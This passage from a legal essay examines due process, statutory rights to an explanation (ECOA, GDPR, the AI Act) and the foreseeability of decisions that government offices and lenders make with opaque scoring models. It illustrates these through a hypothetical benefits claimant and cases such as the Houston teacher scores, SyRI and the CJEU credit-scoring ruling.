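Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples had been destroyed, so they could not have them retested. They knew the laboratory's general methods and had been able to question its director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger argument in one respect, because a drug test detects a physical substance, while the district was trying to measure "effectiveness" with a recent method that experts still disputed.

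The district objected that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets. But he wrote that if the district could not use secret scores without violating its employees' rights, the remedy was to overturn the policy.

For this claim, Smith treated accuracy as only a question of whether the software had correctly applied SAS's own formula to the right data. Whether the formula measured good teaching was part of another claim, that the scores had no rational connection with the goal of employing effective teachers. The teachers lost that claim, so they could demand a way to check the calculation but not a better formula. One of their experts had conceded that there was fairly good evidence of a correlation between the scores and teachers' effect on test results, and Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools which may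 produce only marginal results".

Winmill had been stricter about Idaho's tool, holding that its unreliability itself violated due process. But his ruling concerned a state that knew its tool failed many people and had never checked how many. A court might accept a tool with a similar error rate if the agency tested it and corrected its mistakes.

The Houston decision was also only preliminary. Smith found enough evidence for the procedural claim to continue, but the district could still have won at trial. The district settled in October 2017, agreeing to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the standards Smith had described.

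### Whether a low error rate is enough

Neither Idaho nor Houston showed that its system made fewer mistakes than people would. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency with such evidence would probably satisfy *Mathews* without much difficulty, even if nobody could explain the individual results.

Their argument follows the three factors. The person's interest is the same whether a clerk or a model decides. A more accurate model reduces the risk of a wrongful loss, and an automated one saves the government time and money. They also cite a footnote in *Mathews* in which the Court said that judges assessing a procedure must consider its overall rate of error. Elsewhere in the opinion, the Court said that the rules should be shaped by the risk of error in cases generally, not in rare exceptions.

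Coglianese and Lehr would still require the agency to disclose the data it holds about the person, the model's error rate on test cases, and evidence that the software ran correctly.

One weakness of the argument is that the second factor in *Mathews* includes the value of safeguards as well as the risk of an initial mistake. Suppose that clerks at Ana's office stop 1,000 benefits a month and are wrong about 300 of them, while the model would be wrong about only 200. If two-thirds of the clerks' victims can answer the stated reason and get their money back, 100 errors remain. If only a quarter of the model's victims can show that an unexplained score was wrong, 150 remain. In general, the share of stopped benefits that stay wrongly stopped is

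*e* × (1 − *c*),

where *e* is the share that were wrong at first and *c* is the share of those errors that claimants get corrected. The model might come out ahead with other numbers, but an agency that reports only *e* has not shown that it does.

An average also doesn't help anyone find an error in their own case. The office would quote the same 20% error rate to all 1,000 people, so the 200 whose benefits it had wrongly stopped could not use that figure to tell that their own decisions were wrong. The controllers in *Banks* had the same difficulty, since even a very good laboratory can mix up two samples.

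In *Mathews*, the Court repeated that the government must give people some form of hearing before the loss of their property becomes final. The three factors determine how elaborate the hearing must be and when it must happen. A very low error rate might therefore justify a short hearing, or one held after the payments stop, but it could not justify denying a hearing altogether.

### What disclosure can and cannot repair

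The disclosures that Coglianese and Lehr recommend would correct some errors. If a clerk had typed Ana's income as $3,100 instead of $1,300, she would notice when she saw the entries. She might find it harder to spot a mistake from another agency's database. Federal agencies combined citizenship data they knew to be unreliable when they overhauled SAVE, a system that states use to check voters' citizenship, according to Campaign Legal Center's *LWV v. DHS Summary Judgment Opinion* (2026). In June 2026 Judge Sooknanan ruled the overhaul unlawful. OPB's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026) reported that she found violations of the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, and that the government could appeal. Her ruling rested on these statutes, not due process, so it does not establish what an individual could demand to contest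 a wrong record.

Disclosure can also expose a miscalculation, sometimes without giving away a trade secret. Coglianese and Lehr point to cryptographic methods for this. The office would first publish a commitment, which works like a sealed copy of the model that it can't later alter. It could then give Ana a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that this exact model produced 0.62 from her entries without revealing the weights. A similar method might have addressed much of Smith's concern about the Houston scores, although the teachers would also have needed assurance that everyone else's data were correct.

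If the model is secret but simple, disclosure can do still more. Once K.C. has Idaho's list of amounts, she can see that her age cost her $3,190.68, even if nobody can tell her why age should matter that much. A complex model has no such list, so Ana could confirm that her entries were true and the software had run properly, and still not know what had pushed her score above 0.60.

She may still be able to contest the decision, depending on what the office has to prove. Her employer's letter can disprove an overpayment, but only if someone tells her that her income is in question and the hearing officer can disregard the score and restore her benefit. Idaho's hearing officers had no power to change a budget. The Houston teachers faced a different obstacle. Their district defined an effective teacher by the score, so even excellent classroom reports could not disprove a teacher's rating. An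 agency will find it hardest to offer a meaningful hearing when an opaque score is its only definition of what it is measuring, even if its software calculates accurately.

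## Statutory rights to an explanation

The US Constitution leaves judges to work out what an agency must tell someone like Ana, and it hardly binds private companies. Some legislatures have passed statutes that impose a duty to explain on companies too. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act entitle people to an explanation of some decisions that organizations make by software or with its help.

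### Why a lender said no

Suppose Ana, now without her benefit, applies for a $2,000 loan, and the lender refuses because its model scores her below the cut-off. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the "specific reasons" for the refusal. Within 30 days of receiving her completed application, the lender must write to her and either state the reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Every lender has this duty, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

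Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give its principal reasons. The lender may not simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If Ana had applied for a loan, a letter that gave only her score would therefore break the law, even if the model was accurate.

The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that she moved too recently, and it may name the age of her car even if she cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. A lawful notice to Ana could read:

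> We are unable to approve your application for a loan of $2,000. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - changes in monthly income
> - length of employment

These reasons are specific to the case but give little detail. Ana might guess that the first refers to her back wages and send the lender her employer's letter, but the act does not require the lender to reconsider.

The commentary describes a way to pick the principal reasons that suits a scorecard, which gives each fact a fixed number of points. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. If those people averaged 40 points for steady income and Ana got 10, her shortfall is 30. If they averaged 25 for length of employment and she got 15, her shortfall is 10, so the lender lists income first. A complex model has no separate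 points for income, because the effect of income may depend on hundreds of other inputs. The lender may use another method if the results are substantially similar. For a complex model, this is usually a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has scored the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, once gave guidance on such models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on one must be able to check its accuracy. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample forms when it was not the real reason. For example, if a model rejected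 an applicant because of her profession, the lender could not cite insufficient income.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the bureau's advice on how good an approximate explanation has to be, but it did not change the act or the regulation. Neither contains an exception for complex models, so a lender that cannot identify its principal reasons still breaks the regulation. State regulators, plaintiffs and courts may also have adopted some of the withdrawn positions, as the law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes.

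### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR covers public bodies as well as companies, and is not limited to credit. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. How much a human must do before a decision falls outside the article is often disputed. An organization may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, she may demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

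If the office that handles Ana's benefits were in an EU country, it would need a law allowing it to stop them based on the score alone, because she has no contract with the office and has not consented. Article 22 does not itself require the office to explain the score. The office could comply with the article while using an opaque model, as long as the authorizing law gave Ana a workable way to object.

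The right to an explanation comes from Article 15, which lets people ask an organization what data it holds about them. For decisions that fall under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Ana would have to ask for this, and the office would normally have a month to reply.

Lawyers disagreed for years about what that phrase required. On the narrow reading, an organization could give system-level reasons, such as a general description of how its scoring worked. Supporters of that reading pointed out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of the particular decision only in its non-binding preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the disagreement in a case about a phone contract.

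### Ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). The refusal was odd because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B appealed, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to say no more than it already had. It had told CK that it combined certain socio-demographic data about her and gave them equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian court found that D&B had not given CK meaningful information, or at least had not properly explained why it couldn't. The decision became final, but D&B added nothing to its answer, and the Vienna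 city authorities refused to enforce the decision because they thought D&B had done enough.

CK then went to the administrative court in Vienna, which had to decide what D&B must hand over. An expert told the court that CK would need at least the data about her that D&B had used, the formula, the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required D&B to disclose this much.

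On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person may require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press summary, adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the organization used, and how. This goes against the narrow reading, because a general description of the scoring, which an organization could write without looking at CK's file, would not explain how it had used her data.

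The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a standard. It held that neither an algorithm alone nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. D&B had given CK too little information, but even a complete formula might not have helped her understand the decision. A formula as simple as Idaho's would be useful, but the weights of Ana's model would not.

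The Court suggested that an organization might instead tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. Computer scientists use the term "counterfactual explanation" for a statement of the smallest change in the data that would have reversed the decision. The Vienna court had to decide whether this information was enough for CK, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute itself.

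The Court held that an organization that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

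In Houston, Judge Smith let the software company keep its secrets, whereas under the European approach an authority or judge can inspect the secret and release part of it. If they release very little, CK has to trust that someone else has checked her assessment properly.

The ruling affects far more than one phone contract because credit agencies assess so many people and the Court had already held, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others draw strongly on it. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to alert the trade association for financial service providers to the judgment.

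### What Ana's office could write

Suppose that a national law does let Ana's office stop benefits automatically, and that she asks for the logic involved. Her form shows an income of €3,900 for March, which is three months' wages of €1,300 each. After the ruling, the office might reply:

> A computer model decided to stop your benefit, and no official reviewed the decision. The model estimates the chance of an overpayment by comparing a claim with earlier claims our auditors checked. It used the income, working hours and household size on your form for March. We stop payments when the estimate is 60% or higher, and yours was 62%. Your form shows an income of €3,900. If it had shown €2,700 or less, with everything else the same, the estimate would have been below 60% and we would have continued to pay you. You may ask an official to review this decision, and you may send us any information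 the form did not cover.

This is far more useful to Ana than the lender's notice, because it gives her a figure to dispute. She can reply that her wages for March itself were only €1,300.

The office could write all of it without understanding its own model. To find the €2,700 figure, it only has to rerun the model with lower and lower incomes until the score drops below the cut-off. This works however complex the model is, so the Court's suggestion suits opaque models.

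This kind of explanation suits Ana's case particularly well because the form has few entries and one of them is unusual. If the model had instead used 2,000 facts about her, and only a combination of 40 small changes would have saved her benefit, a list of those changes might be no easier to understand than the formula. Several different changes may also each be enough to reverse a decision, and the office chooses which to report. It could truthfully tell Ana that she would have kept her benefit if she had two more children, which would not help her find the mistake.

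The Court also did not say that this kind of information is always enough. A national court might want to know more about how the model used Ana's income, for example whether it treated a high figure as a sign of steady earnings or of a badly completed form. An office with a very complex model might be unable to answer, but it could not use complexity as an excuse, because the Court stated that complicated processing does not release an organization from its duty to explain. On a strict reading, then, the office may not use a model for decisions under Article 22 if nobody can explain it intelligibly. The ruling leaves national courts to decide how often that happens.

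### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The dispute is largely about contracts. At present a company may automate a decision if this is "necessary" for a contract, and a customer like CK can argue that automation is never necessary when an employee could have made the decision. The Commission's text would have defeated that argument by stating that automation can be necessary even then.

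The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, dropped the change to Article 22 altogether in its first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. By May 2026 the preamble again dealt with Article 22, but described it as a right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. A June draft, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept that description but appears to have restored the Commission's point about contracts. Under that draft, companies should also choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

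The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mentions no change to Article 22 among the main points. The late revisions described in Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) concerned trade secrets and small companies, so the June wording on contracts may well have survived. The October text is only a negotiating position. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and Article 22 stays as it is until Parliament and the member states agree.

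Even the June wording would make little difference to Ana, whose office cannot rely on a contract. That wording would help the phone operator defend its use of software, but would not excuse anyone from explaining the result under Article 15(1)(h).

A less noticed part of the package could affect explanations more directly. The Commission wanted to let organizations refuse a request for access, or charge for it, if the person was using the right for purposes other than protecting her data. An office might have tried to refuse Ana's request on that ground, because she wants her benefit back. Under the June draft, the organization would have to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as an offer to withdraw the request in return for some advantage. The draft also appears to treat requests meant to disrupt court proceedings or burden public authorities as abusive, which an office might use to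 refuse a persistent claimant.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

An office can avoid Article 22, and with it the clear right under Article 15(1)(h), by having an official make the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act is meant for such cases, among others. It applies when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits and those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

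She may then ask the organization to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. System-level reasons can largely answer the first request, but the second requires case-level reasons. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it adds least when software decides alone.

Suppose again that an auditor opened Ana's file because of the score but stopped her benefit because of her income. The office could write:

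> We use an AI system to select claims for checking. It estimated a 62% chance that we had overpaid you, and we check all claims with an estimate of 60% or higher. An auditor then examined your claim and decided to stop your benefit. Your form shows an income of €3,900 for March, and the limit for your household is €2,000.

The model's opacity is no obstacle here, because the auditor's reason does not depend on the model. But the office might argue that it owed her no such notice, because the auditor based the decision on her income and not on the model's output. The act's preamble gives this argument some support, since it describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output.

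Now suppose that the auditor looked at the score, looked at nothing else and approved the decision. Article 86 would then plainly apply, but the office would have much less to tell her:

> An AI system estimated a 62% chance that we had overpaid you. An auditor stopped your benefit because of this estimate.

Taken literally, Article 86 might allow this, because it requires an explanation of the system's role and of the decision but does not expressly require one of how the system arrived at its output. But the explanation has to be "clear and meaningful" and, according to the preamble, should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A court that took this purpose seriously would probably want at least the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested for CK, which the office could get by running the model again.

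It is uncertain whether Ana could use Article 86 yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems like hers to December 2, 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the affected uses. But the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amendment delayed only particular duties and kinds of system, and left the act's general starting date of August 2, 2026 unchanged. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the main duties, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026.

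An organization could reply that a right concerning high-risk systems makes little sense before the rules for those systems apply. It might also cite the act's transitional rule, which, as adopted in 2024, exempted most high-risk systems already in use until their design changed significantly and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply. Ana's office might therefore have years before it had to answer her, even if Article 86 is already in force.

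To ask for an explanation, Ana would also have to know that the office had used a high-risk system. Article 26(11) requires organizations to tell people when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for that duty. Until it ends, the office may have to explain the system's role if Ana asks, but Article 26(11) does not oblige it to tell her that it used one.

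## Foreseeability and rules that a machine has learned

The rights to an explanation in the GDPR and the AI Act help Ana only after the office has stopped her benefit. Foreseeability concerns what she could have known beforehand. If she had known from public rules that receiving three months' wages in a single payment would end her benefit, she could have warned the office or put some of the money aside.

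People cannot plan around a rule or obey it if they have no way of finding out what it requires. Public rules also restrain officials, because anyone can compare an official's conduct with the text. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that inconsistent decisions are unjust because they treat similar people differently and prevent people from making sensible plans.

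### The European test

In 1972 an English court stopped the *Sunday Times* from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that had caused birth defects, while families were suing the company that had sold it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict free expression only in ways "prescribed by law". The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1979 that this phrase requires the law to be accessible, so that people can find out which rules apply to a case. The law must also be precise enough for a person to foresee, with advice if necessary, the consequences an action may have "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances".

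The Court did not require certainty, which it thought unattainable and likely to make the law too rigid. The newspaper argued that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had applied a new principle against publishing material that prejudges a pending case. The European judges had some doubts about how precisely English law had stated this principle, but found support for it in an 1889 judgment and a standard legal encyclopedia. The newspaper could have foreseen the risk, so the restriction passed this part of the test.

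The Court applies much the same test to other rights, including private life and property. Ana could probably invoke both, because the office processes her personal data and has taken away a payment.

*Sanchez v. France* (2023), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, allows a law to leave officials some discretion if it defines that discretion clearly, as *Roman Zakharov* also required. Malta failed to do this in a case summarized in the Court's guide to Article 8. Maltese law called it "desirable" for a woman receiving fertility treatment to be between 25 and 42. The Maltese courts seemed to accept that this allowed some flexibility, but the authority treated 42 as a strict limit and refused a woman treatment because of her age. The European Court called the Maltese interpretation "incoherent" and held that the refusal was not in accordance with the law.

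### The statute, the model's rule and the result

Suppose benefits law sets an income limit, and a published regulation requires the office to stop payments when its model's score is 0.60 or higher. Ana can read both, so she knows the governing law. She does not know the model's rule, which is the formula that turns the entries on her form into a score. She also does not know the result, which is the score her entries will get.

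Knowing a rule is not always enough to predict its result, and it is not always necessary. With Idaho's list of amounts, K.C. could have worked out her own budget in advance. A Houston teacher with SAS's complete formula could not have worked out her score, because it depended on data about everyone else's students. If Ana's office scored a trial form for her, she would know her result without understanding the rule.

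Even the governing law may be too vague. Russian law let the police process biometric data, including with facial recognition, "in connection with the administration of justice". In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Court strongly doubted that this wording was precise enough, because it seemed to cover any kind of judicial proceedings. The Court was criticising the legislation, so its objection would have been the same if the software had been simple. A statute that let Ana's office stop benefits based on the output of any model it chose would be open to a similar objection.

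If the legislation is clear, the model is the obstacle to foreseeability. The frozen model in Ana's case always gives the same score for the same inputs, but she can foresee its decision only if she can tell, before the office acts, which side of 0.60 her score will fall on. Neither the published cut-off nor a list of the model's weights would let her do that.

The office might reply that she doesn't need to. Taxpayers are entitled to know what is taxable, but not how the tax authority chooses which returns to audit. This is a fair reply if the score only sends Ana's file to an auditor, who then applies the income limit. It fails if the office acts on the score alone, because then the income limit doesn't decide her case. People with the same score whom the office had paid correctly could have read and obeyed the law and still had no warning that the office would act against them.

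### After the quarterly retraining

So far Ana's office has used a single frozen model. Suppose it instead retrains the model every quarter on the latest audited claims. The version in use when it stopped her benefit scored her March form at 0.62. The next version scores the same form at 0.57, so her benefit would have continued. Her facts, the law and the cut-off are the same. Perhaps auditors had recently checked several claims with one unusually high month and found that most involved back wages, so the training gave such months less weight. The office may be unable to tell whether this is the reason.

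Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan include this among the ways in which decisions can be inconsistent: people may fare differently merely because the decision-maker reached them at different times. (Two models that the office trained on the same day could also disagree about Ana.)

Legislatures change rules too, and someone who loses a benefit in March usually has no complaint if parliament raises the income limit in April. But parliament publishes the new limit, and anyone can see whom it helps. Ana's office can run both versions of its model on last quarter's claims and count how many decisions would change. It should probably publish that number, though it may still be unable to describe the people who gained or lost.

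A new income limit also changes what people are entitled to, whereas a new version of the model changes only the office's estimate of whether it overpaid Ana in March. The office therefore cannot answer her by saying that a different rule applied then. If it believes the new version is more accurate, it has a reason to reopen her case.

But the office has good reasons to keep retraining. In *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Janneke Gerards compares a trained algorithm to a snapshot that loses relevance as new data come in. Many developers therefore let their systems keep updating themselves, and Gerards warns that this makes it very easy to lose control of how the systems work.

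### What European courts have objected to

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with self-updating systems in a case about air passengers. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to a police unit in each country, which uses it to look for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit may screen passengers using "pre-determined criteria". For example, it might pick out passengers who buy a ticket at the last minute, pay in cash and fly on a route that drug traffickers often use.

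In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. The court objected to unsupervised learning. It still allowed the criteria to change, and told the police to review them regularly and use experience to reduce the number of innocent people they flag. The police have to settle the criteria before they screen anyone, but they don't have to disclose them to passengers.

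On a narrow reading of the judgment, the police could use a frozen model, or a retrained one if an official reviewed each new version. But the court also said that because artificial intelligence is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. That could deprive passengers of an effective remedy, especially if they suspected discrimination, and could make the required human check of each match pointless. This reasoning applies equally to a frozen model that nobody can understand.

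Commentators have not settled how far the ruling goes. Gerards finds it ambiguous, and thinks it seems to allow machine learning only under very strict conditions. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads it as an attempt to limit the use of self-learning algorithms in developing the criteria, a limit that might cover training that ended before the police used the model. The ruling's reach also depends heavily on what counts as review. An official at Ana's office could check that a new version makes fewer mistakes than the last, but could not read the criteria or weighting that the Court wanted humans to control.

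France's Constitutional Council had reached a similar conclusion in 2018, in its decision 2018-765 DC. A new data protection law allowed public authorities to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Its opponents argued that if an algorithm revised its own rules, the authority would not know which rules it had applied and could not publish them in advance. The Council upheld the law on the understanding that authorities would apply only rules and criteria they had defined beforehand. It held that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

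The Council derived this ban from a broader duty. An authority must have enough command of its algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it applied the algorithm to her. The ban on self-revision does not cover a frozen model, but if the model is too complex to explain, the authority cannot perform the duty on which the ban rests. The ruling therefore casts doubt on the use of opaque models in general, though only when they are the sole basis for an authority's decision.

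The French law also bars an authority from deciding by an algorithm alone if it can't disclose how the algorithm works in principle without revealing a protected secret. If someone appeals to the authority, it must reconsider without relying exclusively on the algorithm. An official would then have to look at Ana's case, and she could mention the back wages.

Secrecy was the main problem in the Dutch case about SyRI, a system that combined records from several public bodies and produced "risk reports" on people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The legislation allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and property. The government said the system used a simple decision tree, which gave people points for risk indicators and flagged those whose total passed a cut-off. The government would not reveal the indicators or the model, because people might then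 adjust their behavior.

In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court said it could not check the government's description of SyRI, a fraud-detection system. The court assumed that the government was not using deep learning, which typically produces very complex models, although the legislation left room for it. It set out the European test that law be accessible and foreseeable, but did not decide whether the SyRI legislation met it. Instead, it held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life.

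The court objected to secrecy combined with weak safeguards. The legislation did not disclose which facts pointed to fraud or how officials had validated the model. It did not require the government to tell people that it had produced a risk report about them, even though officials could keep the report for two years. No independent body reviewed projects in advance. The government had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem neighborhoods, and the court could not tell whether the safeguards against bias were adequate because it had not seen the model.

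The judges left open whether stronger safeguards could compensate for a secret model, so the ruling does not require full publication. It is also not a judgment against machine learning, since the court assumed that SyRI involved none. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organizations that brought the case.

### Frozen versions and trial forms

An agency can partly meet these objections by freezing its model and numbering each version. Before Ana's office introduces a new version, an official would test and approve it and announce when it takes effect. The office would keep the old versions so that a court could reproduce the 0.62. It would also need a published rule for claims that straddle two versions, so that a clerk could not choose the version that gave the answer he wanted. These steps would satisfy the narrow reading of the passenger-data ruling and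 the French ban on self-revision. But they only make the changes orderly, and Ana still could not predict what the version that applied to her would decide.

If the office put the model on a public website and let people enter trial figures, she could find out. She might enter the wages she was about to receive, see a score of 0.62, and call the office before submitting the form. She could also check whether working five more hours a week would put her benefit at risk.

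How much a website like this reveals depends on how many facts the model uses, not on how many weights it has. Suppose that Ana's model uses only income, working hours and household size. An adviser could try incomes from €0 to €5,000 in steps of €100, nine levels of working hours and six household sizes, which makes

51 × 9 × 6 = 2,754

combinations. A computer could score them all in moments, and the adviser could print the results as a table for claimants to consult. The European test allows for "appropriate advice", so a court might well accept this. If the model instead used 30 yes-or-no facts, there would be 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion, and no table could cover them. People could still look up their own case, but only if they knew what data the office held. Someone facing a system like SyRI would have to guess what several other agencies had on file.

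A trial score also applies only to the version of the model that produced it. If the office retrains the model before Ana submits her form, she may have relied on a score that no longer applies. The office could solve this by honoring trial scores for a fixed period.

### Are vague laws any better?

Defenders of learned systems can point out that the application of many ordinary laws is hard to predict. Statutes require officials to decide what is "reasonable" or "in the public interest", and two officials may well disagree. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that many laws are unavoidably vague. In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom*, it added that this carried particular weight where prison staff had to screen about ten million letters a year. A benefits office with a heavy caseload could make the same argument. If people could submit trial forms on a website and see the results,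 the office's model might be easier to predict than a caseworker.

That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a model must be perfectly foreseeable, but a vague standard at least indicates what kind of consideration matters. The *Sunday Times*'s lawyers could not be sure how a judge would rule, but they could see that the danger was prejudging a pending case, and could have advised the editor to cut the passages that did so. Earlier judgments gave them reasons they could apply to a new article. Thousands of past scores would give Ana's adviser examples but no reasons, so the adviser might not know whether a late payment of wages would count for or against her.

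The advantage is smaller when officials apply a vague standard without publishing their decisions. An adviser then has no past reasons to study, and the decisions of a model that people can query may be more foreseeable than those of the officials. An agency that relies on this comparison has to let people query the model. Ana's office published only the 0.60 cut-off and gave people no way to query the model.

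### Rules that people can game

The more predictable a model is, the easier it is to game. Sarid and Ben-Zvi's *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* mentions this among the known problems with algorithms in government, and the Dutch government kept SyRI secret for this reason. The reason is awkward because the European test requires law to be foreseeable so that people can adjust their conduct. If publication leads someone to stop hiding income because she knows officials will notice, it has achieved what the legislature wanted.

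The worry is more serious when a model relies on signs of fraud instead of the conduct the law forbids. In a Dutch project that began in 2005, officials compared welfare recipients' water consumption with the living arrangements they had declared. If people knew that low consumption aroused suspicion, someone who claimed to live alone in a flat but had moved in with a partner could leave a tap running. The fraud would continue, and the model would get worse at finding it.

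An agency therefore has a good case for keeping some of how it chooses whom to investigate secret. According to the European Court's guide, foreseeability means something different in secret surveillance than in many other fields. The Hague court was reluctant to apply the surveillance cases directly to SyRI, but its remark about compensating safeguards suggests a compromise in which an independent body examines the secret model on the public's behalf.

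The case for secrecy is much weaker once the model itself decides who loses a benefit. Ana's office could keep its method of selecting audits confidential and still publish the rule it uses to stop payments. Some claimants would no doubt try different working hours on the website until the score came out below 0.60, then put those hours on the form. But the office can check hours and wages against payroll records, and would need to anyway, because people can lie on a form without knowing anything about the model.

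## Individualized assessment and statistical prediction

Even if Ana could look up her score in advance, she could not add her back wages to the model's inputs. Many laws require officials to consider a person's own circumstances, and critics of learned systems doubt that relying on a score can ever meet this requirement.

### Judging Ana by other people's claims

Applied to Ana, their objection has five steps:

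1. The office may stop Ana's benefit only if it has overpaid her.
2. Her score estimates how often auditors found an overpayment in past claims that resembled hers.
3. That number depends on what other claimants, their employers and the office's clerks did. Ana had no part in it.
4. Claims can match in everything the form records and still differ in whether there was an overpayment. Of every 100 claims that score about 0.62, 62 contain one and 38 do not.
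5. An office that acts on the score alone therefore judges Ana by other people's cases and has not assessed hers.

The office might answer that 62% is good enough, because civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. A 1977 example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen shows a difficulty with this answer. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. If the organizers sue one spectator with no other evidence, the chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%. If that is enough, they can win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

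In the best-known reply to the objection, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that all judgment generalizes, so the third step is true of every decision and cannot be what is wrong with this one. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan illustrate the point in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* with a skilled driver who pays more for insurance because she owns a bright red sports car, a type that has more accidents. Some insurers will judge her own driving instead if she installs a recording device. But they can interpret her recordings only by comparing them with those of other drivers, so they are still generalizing, though from a better description of her.

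Human officials also generalize from other people's cases. An auditor who accepts the letter from Ana's employer relies on a belief that such letters are usually truthful, which comes from experience with other employers. If nobody could generalize this way, the auditor could not use the letter either.

Schauer's reply refutes the objection as an argument against scores in general. It doesn't settle how much a decision-maker must consider the individual, and philosophers disagree about this.

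### What it takes to treat someone as an individual

To compare their answers more easily, suppose Ana's office adds the number of late monthly reports to its model, because late reporters have more often been overpaid. Ana's last two reports were late because she was in hospital. The data include the report dates but not the hospital stay, and she again scores 0.62.

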